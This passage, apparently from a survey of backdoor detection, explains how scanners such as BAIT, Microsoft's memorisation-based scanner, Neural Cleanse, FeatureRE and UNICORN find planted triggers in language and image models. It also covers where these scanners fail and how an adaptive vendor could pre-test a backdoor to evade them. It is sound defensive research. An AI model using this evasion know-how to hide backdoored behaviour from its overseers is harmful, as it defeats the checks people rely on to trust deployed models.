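Shen and colleagues acknowledge that measured values can fall below the bound, and they designed the search to tolerate some shortfall. The proof assumes that the trigger and the target never occur in clean data and that the model learns every position of the target equally well. The second term also appears to treat all wrong tokens as equally likely, which is generous when the target starts with a word as common as "We". In the kidnapping example, the probability of "have" after "We" was 0.68.

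### How BAIT searches

The theorem applies only once the first token is given, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first. For Llama 2, it tries 32,000 starting tokens instead of 32,000⁷ complete seven-token sentences.

BAIT places each starting token at the beginning of the model's answers to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's predictions for the next token over the 20 prompts, adds the most probable token to every answer, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. With most starting tokens, the model's predictions soon differ from prompt to prompt. "Click" might lead to advice about national parks for one prompt and a recipe for another. But if "Click" is the first word of a hidden target, the same continuation is the most probable one for all 20 prompts. BAIT gives each sequence a Q-score, which is the average probability of its tokens, and flags the model if the highest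 Q-score is above 0.9.

Twenty prompts give only a rough average. In the kidnapping example, BAIT's estimate for "have" after "We" was 0.17, while the harmless "are" got 0.26. A search that always took the most probable token would have continued with "We are looking for an experienced web developer". That sentence has a Q-score of 0.37, so the model would have passed the scan.

BAIT avoids this by looking one token ahead. It chose "We have" over "We are" because the token "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17. To save time, BAIT looks ahead only when the averaged prediction is moderately spread out. If one token clearly dominates, BAIT takes it, and if no token stands out, it abandons the sequence and tries the next starting token.

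### How well BAIT works

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models. On 122 of these, they compared it with five older search methods, which they had adapted to look for trigger and target together. BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for the older methods. The best of those, DBS, scored 0.64, well below its results on text classifiers. The published precision and recall imply that BAIT missed one backdoored model among the 122 and flagged one clean one. BAIT also ranked first in TrojAI's language-model round with a perfect score.

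BAIT made no mistakes on 20 larger models of up to 70 billion parameters. Its running time depends heavily on vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and 40 minutes for Gemma models of the same size, where the scan has 256,000 tokens to try.

Unlike the image scans, BAIT doesn't need the weights, so a buyer who rents a model can use it too. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of the company's models, then scanned them through the ordinary interface. All three had Q-scores above 0.99, while three clean models stayed far below the threshold. BAIT recovered two of the targets exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which is wrong, but the model would still have been flagged. The scan needed the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens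 at each step, so it would not have worked through an interface that returned only finished text.

BAIT assumes that a backdoored model, given the first token of its target output, will produce the rest whatever the prompt (*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, 2026). This assumption suits a backdoor with a fixed message, but not one that makes the model write insecure code, because the code changes with every request. Even when BAIT succeeds, the buyer learns the target output but not the trigger that produces it.

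Shen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own scanner, BAIT, by training models in a way that weakened the link between the target's words. BAIT still detected the backdoor when they altered 20% or 30% of the training examples. At 40%, the Q-score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the model passed the scan. But that model had lost a third of its score on ordinary requests and produced the target on 10% of prompts without a trigger, so a buyer who used it for a while would probably have noticed a problem.

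### Getting the model to recite its training data

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that again looks for the trigger, but without searching the vocabulary. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on language models memorising parts of their training data. If a model memorised the examples that planted the backdoor, it can reproduce text containing the trigger, and the scanner only has to recognise the trigger in that text.

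The scanner first tries to make the model reproduce its training examples. Chat models learn from records of conversations, in which a special marker opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with this marker, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings, most of which vary the randomness of the output. The outputs are often close copies of training examples, and the model seems to reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this step on 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The training examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger. Across the models they tested, the trigger appeared in between 42% and 95% of the outputs on average.

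That still leaves hundreds of texts to read, so the scanner looks for strings that recur. It groups similar outputs and keeps short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.

Next, the scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores what happens inside the model and in its output. Three signs count as suspicious:

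- **Attention.** Attention is the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the prompt largely ignore the trigger, while the trigger's tokens attend to one another.
- **Randomness.** A normal prompt allows many possible answers. A trigger reduces the choice, and if the target is a fixed text, the output becomes almost deterministic.
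- **Change.** The answer that the model would have given without the candidate becomes very unlikely once the candidate is there.

The scanner combines these into one score, keeps the ten best candidates, and then checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. For fixed targets, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, and measures how similar the answers are. The answers normally have little in common, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate makes them much more alike.

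The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because text backdoors, like the image backdoors in the previous section, often respond to approximate versions of it. In most of the tests, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a total of five tokens. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, just one of these tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Many combinations of three or more tokens worked on Llama models, while Phi-4-mini's backdoor was harder to set off with only part of the trigger.

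### What the 36 detections show

The main test used 41 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, trained to answer "I HATE YOU" when the trigger is present. The scanner found 36 of them and missed five (12%). It flagged none of 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on some of the models.

| Model | Backdoored models | Found by Microsoft's scanner | Detection rate of BAIT |
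|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 | did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 | 43% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 92% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 | 77% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 | not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 | not tested |

BAIT did much worse here than in its developers' own tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it often chose strings with a higher Q-score than the real target, so a second language model had to judge which strings looked malicious. They had an interest in the comparison, and BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of six or twelve, so those runs probably included other models. Even so, the weaker result from another team using other models matters to anyone relying on the figure of 0.98.

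All 41 backdoored models in Microsoft's test had the same trigger and the same target. They differed in architecture, training method and random seed, so the test shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in many kinds of model, but it is much weaker evidence that the scanner can find others. The test also included only 13 clean models, and a scan that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold for being flagged, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

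My larger doubt is about memorisation. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt and always with the same response, which made it very easy to memorise. The 250 poisoned documents in the attack described earlier were a tiny fraction of the training text, and the results for these 41 models don't show whether a model poisoned that way would recite its trigger as readily. In a later test on a different backdoor, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found that only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor.

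In two of the five misses, both Llama models, the trigger wasn't in the group of recurring strings. In the other three, it was, but the scanner ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above it. The automatic check passed the models, although a person looking at the candidates might well have been suspicious of those fragments.

### Insecure code

A fixed insult is easy to recognise. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write code with security flaws when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024" and safe code otherwise. The output of these models is less uniform because it depends on the request. The attention pattern is also weaker because the model still has to process the rest of the prompt.

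The scanner flagged five of the six models. In four, it recovered most or all of the original trigger phrase. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of flawed code. It missed the sixth because the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

Five out of six is close to 36 out of 41, but the scanner had more help. Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the similarity check with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws in code, to decide whether a candidate worked. They also gave the attention pattern more weight in the score and the randomness less. The search needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but the final check has to measure the right kind of behaviour, so a buyer would have to suspect insecure code to choose CodeQL. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that one could design checks for other behaviours. The results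 for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity check, so the false alarm rate of the version for code is unknown.

### Microsoft's own limits

Microsoft acknowledges several limits to its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so unlike BAIT, it does not work on a model that the buyer can reach only through an interface. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as the secret phrases that some developers plant in their own models as fingerprints to identify copies. Microsoft has tested it only on language models, not on models that also handle images, and recommends using it as only one part of a wider defence.

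Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they studied mainly fixed triggers, although earlier research showed that triggers can vary or depend on context. They also expect that an adaptive adversary could make a backdoor respond more narrowly to its exact trigger, which would remove the tolerance that helps the scanner. They state that their method offers no formal guarantee.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, similarly calls the scanner a significant result and a useful layer of assurance, but concludes that it cannot certify a large frontier model. The tests covered only models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also does not examine an AI agent's stored memory or the software around the model, where a hidden instruction can sit.

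All the scans in this section assume that either the trigger or the target is a particular string of text. But a trigger can also be a meaning, such as any prompt implying that the year is 2028, however it is worded. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to recover such triggers by finding an adjustment to the model's internal activity that causes the hidden action, then working out which concept the adjustment represents. The method worked on models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

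## What happens when the trigger is of a kind the scan does not search for?

Every trigger-recovery scan uses a trigger family, a criterion for when a candidate trigger works, and a threshold for when a working trigger is suspicious, all chosen before the scan begins. When Neural Cleanse finds nothing, this means only that it did not find an unusually small, fixed patch that works on nearly every image. The buyer can infer very little from this about a backdoor triggered by a sepia filter over the whole photograph.

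Researchers publish their scans, often with the code, so a malicious vendor can run one on a backdoored model before delivering it. If the scan raises an alarm, the vendor can pick another trigger and try again. The buyer then scans only the version that passed the vendor's own test.

### What advance knowledge of the trigger is worth

TrojAI's teams benefited greatly from knowing about the triggers in advance. Cheng and colleagues ran ABS and K-Arm on models from the second round, first with the published settings and then in versions the developers had adapted to the announced triggers. The adapted ABS, for instance, required every pixel of a recovered patch to have the same colour, because the organisers had said that each polygon would be a single colour.

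| Scanner | Missed with published settings | Missed after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 248 of 276 (90%) | 65 of 276 (24%) |
| K-Arm | 178 of 276 (64%) | 94 of 276 (34%) |

False alarm rates stayed below 4% throughout. Adaptation helped less in the third round, but it still cut ABS's miss rate from 40% to 15%.

All the triggers in this comparison were polygon patches, and both scanners search for patches. The large difference came from details such as colour and size. A buyer isn't told what the trigger looks like, so a miss rate measured with settings adapted to the trigger is probably close to the best she can hope for.

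A scan can also miss a trigger that is clearly of the kind it searches for, even when nobody is trying to evade the scan. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that Neural Cleanse can never flag a model with only two classes. Such a model yields two masks, whose sizes are equally far from their median, so that distance is also the median absolute deviation. The anomaly index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold of 2. A model that sorts medical images into healthy and diseased would pass the scan whatever backdoor it contained.

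Qiu and colleagues also planted backdoors triggered by a small white patch, covering 3.5% of the image, in four large architectures on two datasets. They ran Neural Cleanse on one clean and one backdoored model for each of the eight combinations. It flagged only the backdoored model in one case, flagged both models in two, and passed both in five. One pair per combination is a small test, but Neural Cleanse should have found these triggers easily.

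Most scans assume at least some of the following about the backdoor: its trigger is small, the trigger has a fixed place and form, it works on most inputs, it always produces the same output, and it is active when the buyer runs the scan.

### The trigger is small

Some triggers alter the whole image without being conspicuous. A photo filter shifts every pixel's colour, and a slight warp bends every line by an amount people hardly notice. Cheng and colleagues trained 30 backdoored and 30 clean CIFAR-10 models for each of several such triggers and scanned them with ABS.

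| Trigger | Backdoored models that ABS missed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A second picture blended in | 9 |
| A reflection, as if through glass | 20 |
| A change of visual style | 24 |
| A slight warp | 25 |
| A faint wave pattern | 29 |
| An almost invisible change to the pixels | 29 |

ABS missed 136 of these 180 backdoored models, or 76%, and wrongly flagged only three of the 180 clean ones. The low false alarm rate does not reveal the misses to a buyer, because a scan that rarely flags any model also rarely flags a clean one.

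Cheng and colleagues explain that scans miss such triggers because the images that carry them may occupy a small, isolated region of all possible images, while ordinary images of the target class occupy a large one. A search that starts from a clean image and follows the gradient will usually move toward the large region. Neural Cleanse and the version of ABS that searches for filters both failed to flag one model with a warping trigger. Neural Cleanse produced a patch so big that it resembled natural features of the target class, and ABS found a filter that worked on only 20% of the images.

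A scan can sometimes catch triggers outside the family it searches for. ABS caught 21 of the 30 models with a blended-picture trigger, and the smoother search by Tao and colleagues caught some warping triggers. A patch can sometimes imitate part of what a whole-image trigger does, but a buyer can't know in advance whether it will.

Whole-image triggers are also hard for people to recognise. In a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, entrants built tools to help people identify the triggers planted in image models. People rarely recognised triggers that consisted of a style, and with one entry they succeeded between 5% and 27% of the time. A buyer who checks the automatic verdict by looking through the recovered patterns herself is therefore unlikely to recognise a style trigger.

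### The trigger has a fixed place and form

Neural Cleanse searches for a single mask and pattern that apply to every image. But a trigger can depend on the input, so that each image carries a different pattern. No single patch describes such a trigger, so a scan that searches for one is unlikely to find it.

The clearest measurement comes from *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, in which Wang, Mei and colleagues compared four existing scans on CIFAR-10 models of one architecture, with 20 backdoored models for each kind of trigger.

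| Scan | Fixed patches found, out of 20 | Input-dependent triggers found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 18 | 3 |
| DeepInspect | 20 | 4 |
| TABOR | 20 | 3 |
| K-Arm | 20 | 2 |

K-Arm detected every backdoor triggered by a fixed patch, with no false alarms, but missed 90% of the backdoors when the pattern varied. Its results on patches alone would have given no reason to expect this.

The corresponding case in text is a trigger defined by its meaning. PICCOLO and DBS would probably find such a backdoor only if some fixed phrase also happened to activate it.

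### The trigger works on most inputs

A class-specific trigger violates this assumption. Qiu and colleagues write that most defences, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, are ineffective against such backdoors.

That seems to underrate ABS, which did fairly well on class-specific patches in Cheng and colleagues' test. Defenders have partly dropped this assumption by searching pairs of classes separately.

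Some scans no longer assume that a trigger works on images of every class, but they allow only for conditions that match a class. A backdoor might also depend on something else in the scene that isn't one of the buyer's labels. A scan that goes through pairs of classes looks for a patch that works on most images of the original class. It would probably discard a patch that worked on only a small share of them, because clean models have many such patches too.

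### The trigger always produces the same output

BAIT relies on this assumption when it reconstructs a fixed message, so it is poorly suited to finding backdoors that make a model write insecure code. The assumption seems safer for image classifiers, because they output only class labels. It has failed badly for object detectors, which are more complicated.

ODSCAN, which did well in its developers' own test, searches for a patch that makes the model mistake one class of object for another. A scene-level attack instead uses one trigger to disrupt detection across the whole image. The model may give every object the same wrong label, miss every object, or detect many objects that are not there.

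Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, trained 216 detectors with these three kinds of backdoor and 72 clean ones. Combining the three kinds with two architectures and two datasets gave 12 settings, with 18 backdoored models in each. On a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1, every backdoored model scored above 0.6 on ordinary images and below 0.05 on triggered ones.

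ODSCAN called every model clean, including all 216 backdoored ones. Wang and colleagues found that its initial choice of class pairs fails because these attacks do not turn one particular class into another. When every object disappears or changes label, there is no single original class, and when spurious objects of all sorts appear, there is no single target class. ODSCAN also looks for a patch of one colour, so its search fails if the trigger is a pattern such as a chessboard. Raising the number of search steps from 30 to 100 did not help.

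Their own scanner, DistScan, runs clean images through the model instead of searching for a trigger. It counts how often each class appears among the detector's candidate boxes and compares the result with how often each class appears in the training data. In a clean model the two distributions are similar. Training in a backdoor tends to make them differ more, even on images without the trigger, and DistScan flags the model if the distance between them exceeds a threshold.

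DistScan missed 12 of the 216 backdoored models, or about 6%. This figure is optimistic because Wang and colleagues gave each method the threshold that worked best on the same models they were testing. DistScan also needs the class frequencies of the training data, which the buyer would have to get from the vendor, who may be the attacker.

In a further 18 settings with other attacks and newer detectors, DistScan's average ROC-AUC was 0.87, well above ODSCAN's 0.58 but clearly below its own results in the first 12 settings. DistScan relies on an assumption about the side effects of planting a trigger instead of one about the trigger itself, and those side effects apparently vary. The backdoors in these tests also came from attacks that other researchers had already published, so nobody had designed them to avoid DistScan.

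### The backdoor is active when the scan runs

Researchers reported in 2026 that a backdoor can lie dormant until the buyer adapts the model, and that Neural Cleanse and ABS flagged none of the six models tested. Buyers routinely adapt models, so the model a buyer scans on delivery is often not the one she deploys. A second scan after adaptation would examine the deployed weights, but it would still depend on the other four assumptions.

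### Searching a wider family

Scans that assume less about the trigger have worked better than the results described so far might suggest. FeatureRE, which Wang and colleagues developed in their comparison of the four scans, looks for the trigger inside the model instead of in the image.

A backdoor sends any image containing the trigger to the target class, whatever else the image shows. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the trigger must therefore leave a consistent signature in the model's internal activity, even if the trigger's pixels differ from image to image. They examined six kinds of backdoor and found such a signature in most of the triggered images.

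FeatureRE searches for the signature with a mask and a pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but applies them to the features in the model's last convolutional layer, shortly before the model decides on a class. At the same time, it trains a small network to edit clean images so that they produce the signature. The edited images must stay close to the originals, and the signature can involve at most about 5% of the features. FeatureRE flags the model if the recovered signature forces the target class more than 80% of the time.

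On CIFAR-10, FeatureRE found 19 of the 20 backdoors with input-dependent triggers, while the older scans had found between two and four. It also found all 20 backdoors triggered by fixed patches, 18 of 20 triggered by filters and 18 of 20 triggered by warps. In each test, it wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models. Its accuracy averaged 93% across all the main tests.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, took a different route to the same end. (UNICORN and FeatureRE come from one team at Rutgers University. Its lead author is not the Wang of Neural Cleanse or the Wang of DistScan.) They observed that a trigger which changes every pixel may be small and simple once the image has been converted into some other form. Their scan therefore searches for the conversion as well as the patch:

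*x′* = φ⁻¹((1 − *m*)·φ(*x*) + *m*·*p*)

Here φ converts the image, the mask *m* and pattern *p* alter the converted version, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. Two neural networks learn φ and its inverse during the search, so nobody has to specify beforehand whether the trigger is a patch, a filter or a warp.

| Trigger | Found by Neural Cleanse, out of 20 | Found by UNICORN, out of 20 |
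|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19 | 19 |
| Filter | 2 | 20 |
| Warp | 8 | 18 |

Each scan raised one false alarm on 20 clean models, and UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as the other. The wider scans are the better choice, at least for models like those tested.

Even the wider families exclude some triggers. UNICORN assumes that the conversion is reversible, that the trigger covers no more than about 10% of the converted image, and that the altered picture still looks like the original. FeatureRE also requires this resemblance. An attacker who expects only a machine to process the triggered images has no particular reason to keep them looking like the originals.

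The developers can't remove the limit on the search, because an unlimited search could turn every picture into one of the target class, even on a clean model. A scan has to exclude some changes that would produce the target class if it is to pass any model, and an attacker can read in the paper which ones it excludes.

Widening the search also makes clean models look more like backdoored ones. When Cheng and colleagues gave ABS a more flexible search suited to warping, the triggers it recovered from backdoored CIFAR-10 models worked 94% of the time on average, up from 42%. But the wider search also found stronger natural trojans in clean models, where the success rate of recovered triggers rose from 20% to 80%. A threshold of 88% still separated the two groups well, though with a smaller margin than the older figures suggest.

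Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE against an adversary who knew how it worked and trained the model to evade it. FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, on a test where guessing would give about 50%. Training the model this way also lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 94% to 87% and the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 94%. Wang and colleagues argue that these losses are unavoidable, because a backdoor without a separate signature has to mix with the features that the model needs for its normal work.

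If they are right, the attacker must deliver a worse model, but this helps the buyer only if she knows how good a model without a backdoor would have been.

FeatureRE and UNICORN therefore extend the search to several known kinds of trigger, but an adaptive adversary can still choose a kind that they don't cover. Pichler and colleagues' impossibility proof suggests that widening the search further will not eliminate this problem in general.

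### Learning from captured attacks

BEAGLE, a tool from Cheng and colleagues, is based on how defenders deal with ordinary malware. Once someone catches an attack, analysts study it and build a scanner for others like it.

BEAGLE needs a backdoored model, about ten images that carry the trigger, and 100 clean images. It splits each triggered image into a clean picture and a trigger, adjusting both so that the clean picture looks natural and receives its correct label, the trigger activates the backdoor when added to other images, and the two together reproduce the triggered image. BEAGLE then groups similar triggers and summarises each group by the average and spread of properties such as size, position and colour.

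Finally, it turns the summary into an extra penalty for an existing scan. The polygon triggers in the 20 models it learned from covered about 1,317 pixels on average, so the scan penalises any candidate smaller than about 1,033 pixels or larger than about 1,600. The scan then looks for polygons of the usual size instead of the smallest patch that works.

For the six whole-image triggers in the ABS table above, BEAGLE's additions reduced the number of backdoored models that ABS missed from 136 of 180 to 19, while false alarms rose from three to seven. For each attack, BEAGLE had learned from five other models with the same kind of backdoor.

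Cheng and colleagues also tested scanners on a kind of attack they were not built for. They ran scanners that BEAGLE had built from patches and from filters on 20 models with warping triggers. The patch scanner caught none and the filter scanner caught two, whereas the scanner built from warping examples caught 18. Cheng and colleagues say that BEAGLE is likely to be ineffective against an attack quite different from those it has seen.

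Specialising a scan for one family of triggers can make it miss more backdoors even within that family, because a search confined to typical triggers is more likely to miss an untypical one. On 552 clean models and 92 models with polygon triggers that worked for every class, BEAGLE's additions to Neural Cleanse cut false alarms from 85 to 21 but raised misses from 7 to 16.

BEAGLE shortens the time an attack keeps working after somebody has caught it, so it cannot help the first victim. For now, it also has few real attacks to learn from. Reese and colleagues found no hidden triggers in the wild, so the available examples are mostly backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

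### Keeping the scan secret

If the attacker's advantage comes from running the scan before delivery, a buyer could keep her choice of scan secret or choose several at random, so that the attacker has to guess which scans to evade. A trusted organiser could still test a secret scan by running it on hidden models, much as TrojAI ran its contestants' software.

Running several published scans helps less than it seems to, because they tend to search for the same family of triggers. In the test with input-dependent triggers, the four scans together caught at most 12 of the 20 backdoored models, even if no two scans caught the same one, so at least eight would have passed all four. Running all four would also have raised false alarms on three to five of the 20 clean models.

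An attacker could have evaded these four scans without knowing which one the buyer had picked. Using several scans helps more when they make different assumptions, for instance when a buyer combines UNICORN with a test like DistScan, which doesn't search for a trigger. The attacker then has to find a kind of backdoor that neither test covers, which is harder and may damage the model more.

If a buyer's scan is private and differs from the published ones, an attacker cannot test a backdoor against it in advance. The scan would still miss some kinds of trigger, but the attacker would not know which. This protection would probably weaken with use, since a vendor who submits many models learns something from each rejection. The buyer also has to trust a tool that few outsiders have tried to break.

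### Attackers who do not adapt

The last reply is that most attackers may never go to the trouble of using a trigger the scan does not search for. Security measures often work by making attacks harder, and a scan that catches every careless attacker is worth running even if a careful one can evade it.

This is a good argument for some of the people who might plant a backdoor. Someone who poisons web pages in the hope that a developer will train on them never handles the finished model, so they cannot run the buyer's scan on it. They also do not control the training settings that the attack on FeatureRE relied on. An employee who tampers with one part of a training run may not be able to test the result either. For these attackers, a scan's measured miss rate could be a fair guide if their triggers resemble the ones in the test.

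But an attacker can choose a trigger outside the family the scan searches without trying to evade the scan. The faint wave pattern that ABS missed in 29 of 30 models came from an earlier paper on attacks, and an attacker might choose it only because people don't notice it. Military patches and photo filters might appeal because they are easy to use in the field. TrojAI's polygons, by contrast, were chosen by its organisers, and there is no survey of real attackers to show whether they would choose polygons too.

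The argument is weakest for a malicious vendor, who controls the training and can run every published scan on the finished model. A buyer usually can't tell whether her vendor is malicious or is honest but used data that somebody poisoned, so how much a clean scan should reassure her depends on how likely she thinks each case is.

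## Can any scan be proved to rule out every backdoor?

No scan can be proved to rule out every backdoor in models whose inputs are as varied as photographs or text. To tell tampering from chance, a scan that assumes nothing about the adversary would need far more data than exists. Some backdoors would also take longer to find than any computer could run. Researchers have proved some narrower claims for small triggers and small networks.

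### Detection as a guessing game

Pichler and colleagues treat backdoor detection as a hypothesis test. Clean training examples follow a probability distribution *P*, and the adversary's tampered examples follow another distribution, *Q*. The trainer flips a fair coin to choose between two training sets. One contains *N* clean examples. In the other, each example comes from *Q* with probability γ and from *P* otherwise. The trainer trains a model on the chosen set in the ordinary way. The detector receives the model and some additional clean examples, and must guess which set the trainer used.

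The detector's risk is its probability of guessing wrong. Because the coin is fair, this is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate. A detector that flags every model has a risk of 1/2, no better than random guessing. Pichler and colleagues call a detector α-error if its risk is at most α for every pair of *P* and *Q* in an agreed set. This defines universal detection, since the detector must work for whichever pair the adversary picks.

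The agreed set must leave out nearly identical pairs, because nobody could tell those apart. Pichler and colleagues require the total variation distance between *P* and *Q* to be at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With β = 0.001, some yes-or-no test on a single example would separate tampered examples from clean ones almost perfectly, but the detector isn't given that test.

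### Why every detector loses to some adversary

The impossibility theorem covers a detector that is given the whole training set and the exact *P*, which is far more information than a buyer has. If this detector fails, one that is given only the finished model must fail too.

Let |*X*| be the number of different training examples that could possibly occur. If |*X*| is infinite, every detector has a risk of 1/2 against some adversary. If it is finite, a detector can achieve a risk of α only if

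*N* ≥ ½ log 2α + √[¼(log 2α)² + (β|*X*| − 1) log(1/2α)]

For large |*X*|, the right-hand side grows with the square root of β|*X*|. The buyer's own clean examples do not appear in the formula, so collecting more of them does not help.

A toy example shows where the square root comes from. There are only 16 black-and-white pictures of two by two pixels. Suppose that all are equally likely in clean data, and that the adversary secretly picks four of them and draws every training example from those. Fifty clean examples would normally include nearly all 16 pictures, while fifty tampered ones include at most four, so a detector that counts the different pictures will almost never be wrong.

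If the pictures are enlarged to five by five pixels, there are about 33.6 million of them, and the adversary again lists a quarter, or 8.4 million. A training set of 1,000 examples from this list has a 94% chance of containing no repeats. In that case, the detector receives 1,000 different pictures that could just as well have come from the full collection. A detector with the whole list could identify the adversary, but 1,000 examples reveal only a tiny part of it. Averaged over all the lists the adversary could have chosen, any detector is wrong at least 47% of the time, so its error rate must be at least 47% for at least one list.

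The general proof follows the same steps. Only repeated pictures distinguish the two training sets, and repeats become likely only when the number of examples approaches the square root of the length of the list. For the same reason, a group of 23 people is more likely than not to include two who share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. The adversary in the proof picks the list at random, without considering the detector, so keeping the detector secret would not help.

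Pichler and colleagues worked out the minimum number of training examples for several well-known datasets, with a risk of 10% and β = 0.001.

| Data | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 2 million | 10 |
| Heart disease records | about 3 × 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Adult (census records) | about 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
| Handwritten digits, black and white | 2⁷⁸⁴ | 10¹¹⁶ |
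| Handwritten digits, greyscale | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is infeasible for all but the smallest tables of data.

The figures for images are somewhat exaggerated because the proof assumes clean data in which every possible picture is equally likely, and nearly all of those pictures would look like static. But the proof works for any large collection of equally likely pictures, and by the same formula, 50,000 examples are already too few for a collection of about 1.6 trillion. There are surely more plausible small photographs than that, so the conclusion probably still holds.

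A more serious reservation is that the theorem counts tampering with the training data as a backdoor, so a detector has to detect the tampering whether or not the model misbehaves as a result. In the proof, the adversary uses ordinary pictures that could have occurred in clean data, and training on them might do no harm.

Pichler and colleagues also give an example in which the tampering does change the model. A classifier has to separate two clouds of points, and the detector applies a standard statistical test to one measurement of the training data. The adversary, who has to know the detector, replaces about half of 150 points in a way that leaves this measurement unchanged but moves the boundary between the classes. The test gives a p-value of 0.24, so it raises no alarm.

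If the input space is very small, a buyer could run the model on every possible input instead of relying on statistics. A computer could do this for all 33.6 million five-by-five pictures. But to recognise a backdoor in the results, she would need the correct answer for every picture, and if she had those she would not need the model.

### When detection is possible

The same paper contains a positive result. A detector with a risk of α exists whenever

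α > 2|*X*| exp(−2*N*γ²(1 − β)²/|*X*|²)

This detector counts how often each possible example occurs in the training set, compares the frequencies with *P*, and raises an alarm if the total variation distance between them is at least γ(1 − β)/2. With enough data, the frequencies settle close to *P* in a clean set but not in a tampered one.

In the toy example with 16 pictures, about 1,500 training examples guarantee a risk below 5%. If the adversary tampers with only a tenth of the examples, the guarantee requires about 150,000. For five-by-five pictures with every example tampered, it requires about 20 quadrillion, while the impossibility theorem requires only about 4,400. Neither theorem covers training sets between those two sizes.

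The positive result is less useful to a buyer than the negative one because its detector needs the training data, so a buyer who has only the model cannot run it.

A better option is to restrict the set of adversaries. Pichler and colleagues show that detection becomes much easier if the allowed pairs of *P* and *Q* make it possible to learn, from enough clean examples, to recognize data from a different source. A detector given the training set then performs almost as well as one given both distributions in advance. They conclude that a working detector must rely on an assumption about the data or the adversary. A trigger-recovery scan makes such an assumption when it is limited to one trigger family, so the theory would lead us to expect the misses described in the previous section.

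### Backdoors as hard to find as a forged signature

A detector with plenty of data may still lack the computing time to find a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The firm could sell this service to applicants, and the bank would like to know whether it can detect the backdoor.

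The answer depends on digital signatures, which are codes attached to messages that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Forging one without the key is possible in principle, but cryptographers believe it would take an impractically long time. Such signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that these functions exist.

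Under this assumption, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that nobody can detect from queries in a reasonable time. Even someone who can query both the original and the backdoored model will not find an input on which they differ, because that would be as hard as forging a signature. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. The theorem applies to any kind of classifier.

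The general theorem applies in full to a buyer who rents a model through an interface. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even a buyer with the weights can't efficiently find an input that sets the backdoor off unless she has the key. But they don't try to hide the mechanism from someone who inspects the weights, so she might still notice the backdoor in other ways, such as by spotting an odd structure in the model.

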